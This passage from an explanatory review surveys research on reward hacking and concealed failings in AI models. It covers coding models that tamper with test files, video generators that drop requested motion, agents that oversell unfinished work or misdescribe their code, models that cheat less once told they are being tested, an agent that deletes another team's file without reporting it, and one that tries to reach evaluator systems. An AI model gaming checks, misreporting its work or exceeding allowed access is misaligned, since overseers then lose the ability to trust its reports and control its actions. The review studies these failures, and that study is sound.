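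Khalifa and colleagues then trained models to imitate about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini before the same reinforcement learning. They had kept only solutions that passed the test, a common way to filter training data, but about 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, had passed by cheating. After both stages of training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had previously learned to play honestly cheated in 96% of its answers. Some other models cheated much less, and Llama 3.1 hardly cheated at all. When the researchers removed the cheating examples and repeated the training, the Qwen model's cheating stayed near zero and it reached its highest rate of correct answers, about 78%.

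This is direct evidence that imitation and reward can together produce cheating. Imitation made the model cheat occasionally, and reinforcement learning then strengthened that behavior. The cheating also spread to HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, where it took a new form. The models had learned to tamper with the game's files, but on HumanEval they hard-coded answers for the visible tests. In one Qwen model, the share of hard-coded solutions among those that passed the visible tests rose from 4% to 41%, according to a model judge that agreed fairly well with human reviewers.

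Other training experiments had broadly similar results. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found that in four open models, reinforcement learning with a flawed test checker raised the apparent pass rate above the rate on a stricter checker. Zhao and colleagues cite a benchmark by Thaman in which reinforcement learning raised the exploit rate from 0.6% to 13.9%. Wen and colleagues also varied the training signal in their programming experiment, and the remaining errors became harder for people to catch.

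The preregistered experiment in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, by contrast, found no increase in wrong programs that passed. The kind of flaw may explain the difference. Rewriting a test file works on every problem, so each success makes the model more likely to do it again on the next one. A natural gap in a test suite usually lets through one bug on one problem, which gives the model much less to generalise from.

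## Images, video and speech: blur, stillness and flat voices

Hidden tests can show that a program is wrong, but few pictures, videos or voice recordings can be checked this way, because many different results can satisfy the same request. Developers therefore depend on what people notice and on reward models that predict it. Both can miss errors, as people did when the simulated gripper hid the gap between itself and the object. But some effects that look like concealment, such as blur, can arise even when no rater is involved.

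### Blur from averaging

Suppose a model has to predict the next frame of a video in which a white ball on a black table will roll left or right with equal probability. A common way to train such a model is to minimise the average squared difference between the predicted pixels and the real ones. Take a pixel that the ball will cover only if it rolls left. If 0 is black, 1 is white and $q$ is the probability that the pixel turns white, predicting a brightness of $x$ gives an expected error of

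$$q(1-x)^2 + (1-q)x^2.$$

This is smallest at $x = q$, where it equals $q(1-q)$. For the ball, $q$ is 0.5, so the best prediction is a mid-grey pixel, with an error of 0.25, compared with 0.5 for pure black or white. Across the whole frame, the best prediction is two faint grey balls, one on each side, although no real frame contains two.

The blur can arise without anyone overlooking an error. It also shows where the model can't predict what comes next, much as a good hedge marks a doubtful claim.

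In *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (2018), Blau and Michaeli proved that this kind of accuracy generally conflicts with realism. They considered methods that reconstruct an image $X$ from a damaged copy. If $\hat{X}$ is the reconstruction and $\Delta$ the difference between the two, the most realistic method with an average difference of at most $D$ achieves

$$P(D) = \min_{\hat{X}} \; d(p_X, p_{\hat{X}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\Delta(X, \hat{X})] \leq D,$$

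where $d$ measures how far the distribution of reconstructions is from the distribution of real images. $P(D)$ never rises as $D$ grows. Where it falls, a method that has reached this limit can get closer to the originals only by looking less real. For squared error, perfect realism requires at most twice the minimum error. A model that picks a side for the ball at random reaches exactly that figure. Its frames always look real, but the expected error at each affected pixel is $2q(1-q)$.

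People who rate images usually see the output without the original, so they notice blur but can't tell whether sharp detail is correct. When a model enlarges a poor photograph of a car, for example, crisp digits on the number plate look better than a smear, even if the digits are wrong. Training on raters' approval should therefore push a model to invent detail rather than leave this kind of blur, just as it can push a model to give plausible wrong answers rather than refuse.

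Most current image and video generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps. They also learn by minimising squared error, but the random start leads each output to one possibility instead of a blurry average of several, so blur in their finished pictures usually has another cause.

Generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older family of image generators, could leave objects out of a scene. In a GAN, one network produces images and a second, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real ones. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) used software that labels the objects in a picture to compare generated scenes with the training photographs. Some kinds of object, including people, were much rarer in the generated scenes. When the researchers had a GAN reconstruct particular photographs, it left the difficult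 objects out entirely rather than drawing them badly.

A church without visitors looks real, so a discriminator that judges one picture at a time has little basis for rejecting it. The missing people become obvious only across a whole collection of images. In theory, an ideal discriminator could use the shortage of people as a clue, so these gaps also reflect the limits of both the generator and the discriminator. No person rated the images during training, so this case shows omission only under an automatic rater.

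### Why slow clips win comparisons

Current video generators are better at scenes with little movement than at lively ones. For example, they may leave an arm off a spinning dancer, but usually not off one who hardly moves. *DenseDPO* (Wu, Kag and colleagues, 2025) examined how this affects a model trained on people's choices between clips.

The researchers, most of them at Snap, generated two five-second videos for each of 30,000 prompts that called for movement. Two annotators compared each pair and could declare a tie, and a reviewer corrected mistakes. The annotators judged how well the videos matched the prompt, their visual quality and their consistency over time, but had no separate criterion for the amount of movement. About 10,000 pairs had a winner, which the researchers used for direct preference optimisation.

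Such choices can favour stillness even when annotators are indifferent to movement. Suppose that 60% of fast clips have a visible flaw but only 20% of slow ones do, and that an annotator picks the flawless clip and declares a tie if both or neither have a flaw. In comparisons between a slow clip and a fast one, the slow clip wins 48% of the time and the fast one 8%. The slow clip therefore wins 86% of the comparisons that have a winner.

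The trained model did produce videos with less movement. On 128 difficult prompts, its movement score from VisionReward, a reward model that scores several aspects of a video separately, fell from 0.680 before training to 0.535. On another 419 prompts, the score fell from 0.840 to 0.709. Visual quality and consistency improved on both sets. When the prompt asked for a dancer making precise, isolated movements, the original model drew deformed limbs. The trained model drew the limbs correctly, but the dancer barely moved. Wu and colleagues cite two earlier projects in which other video models lost movement in a similar way.

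This is omission, because the calmer clips lacked movement that the prompt had requested. The annotators were right that these clips had fewer flaws. When a separate comparison asked about movement directly, participants noticed that the model's videos were less dynamic.

### Pairs with the same motion

To remove the bias, Wu and colleagues created pairs in which both clips move in the same way. They mixed a real video $x$ with random noise $\epsilon$,

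$$x_{\eta} = (1-\eta)\,x + \eta\,\epsilon,$$

and had the model remove the noise. They set $\eta$ between 0.65 and 0.8. Enough of the real video then remains to fix the overall movement, but details such as hands and faces come out differently each time. Repeating the process with different noise gives two clips of the same dance with different flaws, so speed can no longer decide which one wins.

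The researchers trained one model on about 10,000 such pairs, with the same prompts, annotation procedure and training method as before. For another model, DenseDPO, annotators judged each second of the video separately. In more than 60% of the pairs, each clip was better than the other in some seconds. Judging 10,000 pairs this way took about as long as judging 30,000 pairs of whole clips.

The movement scores in the table come from VBench, a set of automatic video tests, and the visual quality scores come from VisionReward. VideoJAM-bench contains the 128 difficult prompts, and MotionBench contains the other 419.

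| Training | Movement, VideoJAM-bench | Movement, MotionBench | Visual quality, VideoJAM-bench | Visual quality, MotionBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84.2 | 83.7 | 0.192 | 0.112 |
| Fine-tuning on real videos | 83.3 | 84.9 | 0.205 | 0.105 |
| Ordinary preference training | 80.3 | 72.6 | 0.371 | 0.172 |
| Matched motion | 84.7 | 80.0 | 0.341 | 0.152 |
| Matched motion, judged by the second | 85.4 | 84.7 | 0.376 | 0.179 |

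Matching the motion eliminated the loss of movement on VideoJAM-bench and about two-thirds of it on MotionBench. Only the pairs had changed, so the loss came largely from the pairs that people compared, and preference training does not inevitably reduce movement.

However, the experiment doesn't show that removing the speed difference accounted for all of the improvement, because the matched clips also came from real footage with plenty of movement, which gave the model better examples than it could have generated from scratch. A cleaner test would keep the original pairs but select them so that the faster clip won as often as the slower one. Wu and colleagues also don't report how often annotators chose the slower clip, so their account of the annotators' choices rests on observation and on what happened after training.

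A video model can raise its visual quality score by fixing flaws or by reducing movement. On VideoJAM-bench, ordinary preference training and DenseDPO had almost the same visual quality scores, 0.371 and 0.376. But the model with ordinary training made calmer videos, which are easier to keep free of flaws. DenseDPO's videos had as much movement as the original model's, so its score is much stronger evidence of repair. Comparing flaws in videos with equal movement would show how much ordinary training had improved the model.

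Random annotator mistakes had a different effect. When the researchers randomly reversed 40% of DenseDPO's labels, visual quality fell from 0.376 to 0.250, but VisionReward's movement score hardly changed, going from 0.680 to 0.668. This fits the theory that random mistakes mainly slow improvement, while consistent ones can steer a model in the wrong direction.

Stillness can also come from the training videos. Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminator-Free Direct Preference Optimization for Video Diffusion*, fine-tuned a small video model on real clips without any preference judgments. They describe the results as cleaner but nearly static, probably because the training clips contained little movement. Their evidence is a few examples, and the 30 people in their user study disagreed, with average ratings for motion rising from 2.32 to 2.92 out of 5 and ratings for visual quality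 falling from 3.12 to 2.98. In the DenseDPO experiment, fine-tuning on real videos changed movement by only about one point in either direction, so it can't explain the much larger loss of movement after preference training.

### One frame repeated for five seconds

Reward models can learn the same bias from human choices. Wu and colleagues took 10,000 generated videos and made a frozen version of each by repeating a single frame for the full five seconds. They then had two reward models compare the frozen version with the original:

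| Repeated frame (of 121, counting from 0) | VisionReward scored the frozen version higher | VideoReward scored the frozen version higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.6% | 20.3% |
| 24 | 68.3% | 17.8% |
| 48 | 69.8% | 17.7% |
| 96 | 69.1% | 17.9% |

The prompts required movement, so a frozen picture fails the task. It may still be better than the original if the original is badly distorted, which could explain some of VideoReward's choices. This is a poor explanation for VisionReward's choices, because VideoReward judged the same videos so differently.

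Wu and colleagues trace the difference to how the two models calculate an overall score. VideoReward takes a plain average of its scores for separate qualities. VisionReward's developers weighted its scores to best predict human preferences, which were negatively correlated with how much objects moved. That correlation is also indirect evidence, from a different set of comparisons, that people tend to choose calmer clips. Wu and colleagues recommend predicting each quality separately instead of training a reward model on overall preferences, but call their analysis preliminary.

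Matching pairs for motion doesn't fully protect against a biased rater. When VisionReward supplied the preferences for matched pairs, the trained model's movement score was 0.622, compared with 0.652 when people supplied them and 0.680 before training. With OpenAI's o3 as the rater, the score was 0.621 when it judged whole clips and 0.672 when it judged each second. The comparison isn't exact, because the automatic raters labelled more videos than people did.

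### Rules that reward movement

Another remedy is to change what the rater looks for. Zhu, Chen and colleagues at Alibaba (*Diffusion-APO*, 2026) trained two ranking models, one for videos of people and one for other subjects. They started with 72,000 pairs of videos that people had compared for distortion and realism, then added 10,000 pairs in which one clip was artificially slowed down but its individual frames were just as good. They described stillness as a shortcut that lets a generator avoid distortions.

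Their instructions tell the ranking model to choose the less distorted clip, or the one with more movement if the distortions are similar. In the invented example above, this rule would turn every tie between a fast and a slow clip into a win for the fast one. The fast clip would then win 52% of comparisons, and the bias would nearly disappear. But if 80% of fast clips had a flaw, the slow clip would still win 64%, so the tie-breaker helps least with the movements that a model most often gets wrong.

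The first stage of training with these ranking models reduced the share of visibly distorted videos from 14.0% to 7.5%. After further stages, the finished model scored 57.5% for movement on VBench, compared with 52.9% for the public model it was based on. This suggests that the model learned to fix distortions, since hiding them by making videos stiller would have reduced movement. But Zhu and colleagues didn't train a version without the new rules, and later stages used other data and methods, so it is unclear how much the rules contributed.

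Movement is still a weakness of leading video generators. In *MotionInsight*, Zhan, Ma and colleagues (2026) had people rate the motion of a chosen object in videos for 166 difficult prompts. Real videos averaged 4.81 out of 5 for physical plausibility, compared with 3.51 for OpenAI's Sora 2, 3.08 for ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and 2.25 for Google's Veo 3.1. A generator could therefore still gain approval by avoiding difficult movement, though these ratings don't show whether any of the three does.

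Zhan and colleagues also found that existing automatic evaluators often miss subtle faults, such as fingers becoming distorted, partly because they use only a sample of frames. Their own evaluator follows points on the object throughout the video and scores whether the object keeps its shape, moves smoothly and obeys basic physics. None of these scores measures how much the object moves, so a nearly still object could do well on all three. A developer who used the scores for training would need to reward the requested amount of movement separately.

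### Blurred backgrounds and soft textures

Many generated pictures share an "AI look", with glossy surfaces, smooth skin and a blurred background. When the image company Krea released a model developed with Black Forest Labs in 2025, it blamed part of this look on automatic scorers. According to *FLUX 1 Krea*, the LAION Aesthetics scorer strongly favours pictures of women, blurred backgrounds, overly soft textures and bright images. Developers often use this scorer to select training images, so a model can learn these preferences before anyone rates its output.

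Krea was promoting a model designed to avoid this look. BFL's *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, from Krea's partner, describes the problem as oversaturation and doesn't mention blur. When introducing a later model, Krea (2026) complained more generally that most image models default to something "polished, safe, and nice".

A blurred background could also hide errors. It can turn a crowd of malformed faces into patches of colour, and softening skin removes the need to render realistic pores. The blur is masking errors if people approve more of such pictures because they no longer notice what is wrong.

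A simpler explanation is that people like shallow focus. Portrait photographers blur backgrounds to draw attention to the subject, though real photographs have no generation errors to hide. Many of the training images that LAION Aesthetics selects are also ordinary photographs, so hiding such errors can't fully explain why it tends to select blurred ones. A generator may be copying a popular photographic style.

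The scorer's low resolution is another reason for doubt. *FLUX 1 Krea* reports that many aesthetic scorers are versions of CLIP, an older image model that works at 224 by 224 pixels. Shrinking a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels to that size combines about 21 original pixels into one. A small malformed face may vanish, and blurring it beforehand would then not raise the score. The blur could still make a difference to a person who sees the full-size picture.

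Researchers could separate the two explanations by collecting generated pictures with flawed backgrounds and others with sound ones, blurring half of each group, and having people rate them all. If people just like blur, it should raise ratings by about the same amount in both groups. If blur hides errors, it should raise the ratings of the flawed pictures more. Neither Krea nor the studies of image rewards described below made this comparison, so the claim that models learn to use blur to hide errors remains a conjecture.

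Some reward models favour sharpness over softness. *AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard image reward models place too much weight on bright lighting, high contrast, sharp details and compositions centred on people. In one example, the prompt asked only for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a snowball. After 500 steps of training on the reward model HPSv3, the generator added a person and still got a high score. Adding a person, unlike leaving people out as the old GANs did, gives the generator more opportunities for visible mistakes.

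### Errors in plain view

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator called Janus-Pro with several rewards, including HPS, which predicts human preferences; GDino, an object detector; and ORM, which checks whether the picture matches the prompt. Under every reward, they found pictures with obvious errors, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. This is the opposite of what we would expect if image models mainly learned to hide errors, since training on a reward should then leave fewer visible ones.

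The rewards also affected style in different ways. HPS led to vivid, oversaturated colours, while GDino and ORM led to simpler scenes built around the requested objects. This simplicity may be a form of omission, but it is also a reasonable response to a simple prompt.

To find out why the errors survived, the researchers collected 202 pairs of images for the same prompts. In each pair, people had judged one image free of artifacts (unrealistic distortions) and the other flawed by them. The table shows in how many pairs each scorer rated the clean image higher, the flawed image higher, or both the same.

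| Scorer | Clean image higher | Same score | Flawed image higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 |
| GDino | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 |

HPS did little better than chance. LAION's Aesthetic Score, the kind of scorer that Krea criticised, did worse than chance, and GDino and ORM usually gave both images the same score. When a scorer already fails to detect artifacts, neither fixing nor hiding them does much to raise a generator's reward, so the errors can stay where any person would see them.

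The evidence that training adds artifacts is weaker than the evidence that scorers miss them. Hong and colleagues show example pictures but don't count artifacts before and after training. They also had GPT-4o rate realism on a separate set of prompts. The 1-billion-parameter Janus-Pro model's realism rating rose under every reward, from 0.355 to between 0.410 and 0.495. The 7-billion-parameter model's rating fell from 0.547 to 0.475 with HPS and to 0.517 with GDino, but rose with the other rewards. These ratings also reflect faults such as unnatural colours, so it's unclear how much of any change came from artifacts.

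For their own remedy, ArtifactReward, the researchers ask a vision-language model whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts and use the probability of "no" as the reward. They refined the question's wording on about 200 labelled images, so ArtifactReward's result in the table may be somewhat optimistic. Adding this reward to the others raised GPT-4o's realism ratings for both models in every case. With HPS, for example, the larger model's rating rose from 0.475 to 0.661. This suggests that the models fixed errors rather than hid them, but no separate study had people judge the trained models' pictures. A generator could still learn artifacts that both automatic judges miss.

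### Flat voices

In speech, the equivalent of blur is flat intonation. Suppose half the speakers in a set of recordings raise their pitch from 200 to 240 hertz at the end of a sentence and the other half lower it to 160. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is a steady 200 hertz, a flat ending that no speaker used.

Older speech synthesisers smoothed their output in this way. In *A Speech Parameter Generation Algorithm Considering Global Variance for HMM-Based Speech Synthesis* (2007), Toda and Tokuda added a term that favoured a natural amount of variation, and listeners found the speech considerably more natural. A flat voice alone is therefore not evidence that a rater rewarded flatness.

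*No Verifiable Reward for Prosody* (Shin, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) found that training text-to-speech models to be intelligible lowered their error rates but made their speech monotone and unnatural. In this kind of training, a speech recogniser transcribes the generated audio, and the model gets a higher reward when the transcript matches the intended text. Adding a reward for sounding like the target speaker made training less stable and increased the errors.

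A transcript records the words but not the intonation, so a model loses no reward by speaking in a monotone. An even delivery may also be easier for a recogniser to transcribe, in which case the reward would favour it. Listeners can hear the flattening immediately, so it hides nothing from them. The lower error rate may reflect real repair, and the lost intonation may be a new fault that the recogniser doesn't measure.

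Shin and colleagues restored the intonation with human preferences. Each round of direct preference optimisation used only a few hundred pairs of recordings that people had compared. On material from Korean call-centre conversations, listeners preferred the resulting speech to that of the model trained for intelligibility and of strong commercial systems, while its error rate remained competitive. In the DenseDPO experiment, by contrast, human comparisons reduced movement, probably because the video annotators had no separate criterion for it, whereas Shin and colleagues used comparisons specifically to improve natural intonation.

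## Models in use: are visible failings repaired or better hidden?

A listener notices a flat voice immediately, but someone who gives an AI agent a whole research project may need days to discover which parts it skipped. Large, open-ended jobs have no answer key, and few people have time to check every step. In theory, a model should gain more from hiding a failing here than on a short exam question. The evidence about such work comes from users of finished models and outside testers, who can see what the models do but can't isolate the effect of training because they don't know how the developers graded the models' work.

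### One researcher's experience

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) describes Ryan Greenblatt's experience with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, reports that the models often oversold their work, played down or omitted problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished. This happened mostly on large or difficult tasks whose results no program could easily check. His impression is that AI systems are improving faster at making their work seem good than at doing good work.

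One task was to reproduce a paper on the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A is B fails to work out that B is A. Greenblatt told Opus 4.5 to work on its own and be thorough. It often skipped substantial parts or did less than he had asked, and didn't mention this in its report. After large tasks, the models typically wrote a long list of what they had done, sometimes with check marks. Some reports listed a missing piece under limitations without making clear that the model had simply skipped it.

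Greenblatt found that the models tended to skip the harder parts of a task, where nobody could tell at a glance whether the work was complete. We would expect this if training had favoured omission, but also if the models couldn't do those parts. Their claims to have finished are therefore stronger evidence of concealment than the gaps themselves.

He also had separate copies of the model review the work. Their reviews were reasonably accurate on fairly simple tasks. On harder ones, the write-up sometimes convinced them that the first model had achieved something it hadn't, occasionally even when he had told them to look for that kind of cheating. When a model started its own reviewers, it sometimes gave them instructions that led to much less critical reviews. The verdicts could also have surprisingly little to do with real progress, partly because runs that cheated accomplished less but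 looked better. Anyone using the verdicts to choose between runs could therefore pick a worse one.

Several of Greenblatt's observations are more encouraging. When he asked a model whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically said at once that it had not. It also responded readily when a human user hinted that something was missing, but it often made excuses when an AI reviewer pointed out a gap. He had not seen a Claude model tell a direct and obviously intentional lie.

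He also found Opus 4.6 significantly better than Opus 4.5. Some of the practical benefit came from the fact that it could take in 1 million tokens at once, compared with 200,000 for Opus 4.5. The trouble usually began around 500,000 to 700,000 tokens, so fewer tasks were long enough to trigger it.

The quick admissions mean a user can get the missing information by asking. But as Greenblatt points out, they also suggest that the model may have known, at some level, that its work was incomplete when it claimed to have finished.

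He tentatively blames reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to check, which may have rewarded models for skipping parts where a failure would be obvious and not mentioning that they had skipped them. He suspects the models have a jumble of habits that happened to score well in training, and doesn't think they have a coherent goal of deceiving people. Opus 4.5 also often stopped just before reaching its text limit, so it may have learned to finish before then. That would explain why it stopped early, but not why it claimed the work was complete.

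Greenblatt's use of these models is unusual because he gives them very hard tasks and often lets them run for a long time unsupervised. He expects people who work closely with a model on ordinary programming to see much less of this behaviour. Some people told him that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, oversells less but is less competent on loosely specified work. He gives no counts, so his claim that appearance is improving faster than substance is an impression. Testing it would require measuring both in successive models.

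He forecast a 70% chance that within a year the behaviour would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer be among the main obstacles to using the models, and a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. Both figures are for tasks as hard for future models as his were for Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He was more confident that models would stop quitting early than that they would stop overselling. He also thought it very likely that similar behaviour would persist on work so hard to check that experts often disagree about it.

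### Reports from other users

Other people's complaints cover a wider range of work. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents from sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. A language model labelled the reports, and each can have several labels. The most common label is overeagerness, which appears on 43.4% of reports and in Greenblatt's account includes deleting files or changing settings without permission. Reward hacking appears on 6.0%, spoofed metrics on 2.4% and tampering with tests on 1.2%.

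Nobody has verified these reports, and their proportions are a poor guide to how common hidden errors are, because people can report only what they notice. A user will probably notice a deleted folder but may never find out about a silent failure in a program. If models became better at hiding their errors, a reader of a collection like this could even conclude that the models had improved.

Even the strongest models still make many errors that they could either fix or hide. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work and that none met the standard it expects of employees. The six included the two that lead Epoch AI's overall capabilities index.

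### Lower cheating rates in an independent test

On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan, which tests the safety and security of AI models, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its results. The tracker includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that each variant ran five times.

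The table shows eight of the 20 models. The rates for the two Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's Ukrainian-language news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), and the rest come from Gray Swan's site.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
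| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places. The difference between them and the models at the bottom is much too large to be chance, but the small differences at the top mean little. A single cheat in five attempts at one scenario would produce a score of 0.8% if that scenario had only one variant. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, so a low average does not rule out a consistent weakness.

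Gray Swan defines cheating to include tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In an example from Faisal, an agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of files shared by several teams. It cheated by deleting a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and it did not file a report, which made the deletion harder to discover.

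Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that they stay out of training data. The best models are therefore unlikely to have memorised the right behaviour, which supports the view that they actually cheat less. But the score counts only the cheating that Gray Swan recognises, so, like an approval rate, it can also improve because failings are harder to spot.

If a model cheats in 20% of runs and the grader recognises 60% of those cases, the measured cheating rate is 12%. That rate would fall to 4% either if the model cheated in about 7% of runs, or if it cheated as often as before but the grader recognised only 20% of cases. The measured rate also describes behaviour only under test conditions, which matters if a model acts differently when it detects a test.

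### False descriptions of the solution

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 also did well on an unfinished benchmark from Goodhart Labs, cheating about 10% of the time on average, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. The breakdown by environment was less reassuring, since Fable's rate was close to zero in almost every environment but two environments accounted for most of the cheating.

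In the remaining cases, Fable 5.2 falsely described its solutions. It claimed that they used slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, and the difference materially changed what the solutions did. When Peralice skimmed the runs that the automatic graders had marked as cheating, these descriptions sounded honest, so the cases at first looked like grader mistakes.

These descriptions are a clear example of persuasion, because they briefly convinced an experienced tester that the grader was wrong. The grader still caught the cheating, but a user who had only the description, or a model judge that trusted it, might not have. We don't know whether earlier models misdescribed their work less often, because peralice gives no counts.

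Fable 5.2 also cheated on a task with a known flaw in the public benchmark TerminalBench 4.0. Peralice raised the target score so that it was hard to reach honestly. Fable 5.2 then did an unusual amount of work outside the function the benchmark measured and tuned its program to the specific test cases. Peralice's impression is that the model lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5, and that the large improvement applies only to a narrower set of exploits.

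The benchmark runs and the follow-up took a couple of days, and peralice calls all the results very tentative. They also conflict with Gray Swan's results, in which Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 scored the same, so the size of the improvement apparently depends on the tasks.

### When a model knows that it is in a test

One of Goodhart Labs' environments was a honeypot, a task with a tempting shortcut built in. In it, peralice compared runs with and without one extra line telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour.

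| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line hardly affected Fable 5.1 but reduced Fable 5.2's cheating by about four-fifths. A tester who used only the version with the line would have concluded that Fable 5.2 almost never cheats. Without the line, Fable 5.2 still cheated much less than Fable 5.1. That difference could reflect repair, or Fable 5.2 could sometimes have recognised the test without help.

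This test used one environment and one wording, which peralice picked because it had made the most telling difference in earlier tests. The post's original title called Fable 5.2 "Very, Very Paranoid", but peralice changed it after another researcher, Tim Hua, raised doubts in a comment. Part of the effect also has an innocent explanation. The model could infer from a line about measuring behaviour that the tester cares about how it reaches the goal, so it may have understood the task differently rather than behaved better because someone was watching.

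Anthropic has found other signs that its newest models take tests into account. It looks inside its models for evidence that they treat a situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found such evidence in 43% of its audit conversations with Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema argues that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness improves or worsens behaviour. We therefore can't infer from the 43% how much worse the model would behave outside tests.

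Unclear instructions can also make a model look dishonest. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment that tests the chess "ability" of OpenAI's Astra model. Astra used a chess engine in all 20 games, won 19 and drew one, and never disclosed the engine in its final report. After Hoang defined "your own ability" as relying on one's own knowledge and reasoning, Astra didn't use the engine in any of five further games.

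A model trained to use tools might reasonably count a chess engine as part of its ability, so the original result may not be cheating. Not disclosing the engine is harder to excuse, because it would have misled readers of the report about how well the model plays. Still, a developer or tester can lower the cheating rate without changing the model by writing clearer rules.

### Whether models admit to cheating

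The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found that asking models is an unreliable way to discover hidden cheating, although Greenblatt discovered unfinished work that way. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) describes cybersecurity tests in which models had to find a hidden string of characters while following set rules. Every model broke the rules, or tried to, in some runs.

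The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports cheating rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Each model had 475 runs, so a difference of two or three percentage points could easily be due to chance. AISI found no clear trend with capability and concluded that how developers train a model matters a great deal. It regards the rates as lower bounds because the automatic monitor used to detect cheating may have missed some.

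AISI found that models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat when asked, and described them as wrong less than half the time. Even when they acknowledged what they had done, they often called it allowed, which AISI says may reflect a genuine misunderstanding. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* described this less carefully, reporting that most models would not admit to having done anything wrong. AISI's findings make self-reports a poor way to detect cheating, but they don't establish that most models deny it.

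The result may differ from Greenblatt's experience because the questions were different. Whether a task is complete is usually a matter of fact, while whether an action was suspicious or prohibited depends on how the model interprets the rules. The models and tasks also differed.

The models often didn't discuss the cheating in their written reasoning, so that wasn't a dependable guide either. In some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. The most extreme behaviour occurred during a task that AISI had accidentally made impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert but caused no damage. As in *ImpossibleBench*, the model had no honest way to succeed, so this case is stronger evidence of persistence than of concealment.

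AISI also reads the transcripts by hand to keep cheating from inflating its published results. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, those results contain no undetected cheating. It expects this checking to become harder as more capable models find less obvious ways to cheat.

### Training that teaches a model to follow its grader

A fall in visible misbehaviour could also mean that models have become better at working out what their graders want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking, which they define as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. A model that cheats by skipping difficult tests out of habit is not reward-seeking, while a reward-seeking model can behave honestly if it believes that its grader rewards honest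 work.

Ordinary tests can't detect the difference when the grader and the developer want the same thing. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore trained two copies of the same model on invented documents with opposite accounts of what each party wants. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a behaviour $f$ and the developer prefers the opposite. In the other copy's, the roles are reversed. The grader gap is

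$$\text{rate of } f \text{ in the first copy} - \text{rate of } f \text{ in the second copy}.$$

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference more than the developer's. The comparison matters because reading about a behaviour could make a model do it more often for reasons other than the grader's preference. Stating the grader's preference in a prompt is less reliable, because a capable model may recognise the experiment. In one example the researchers picked, a model sided with the user and explained that graders would reward this choice.

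Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one test, the model promised a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool and then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
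|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

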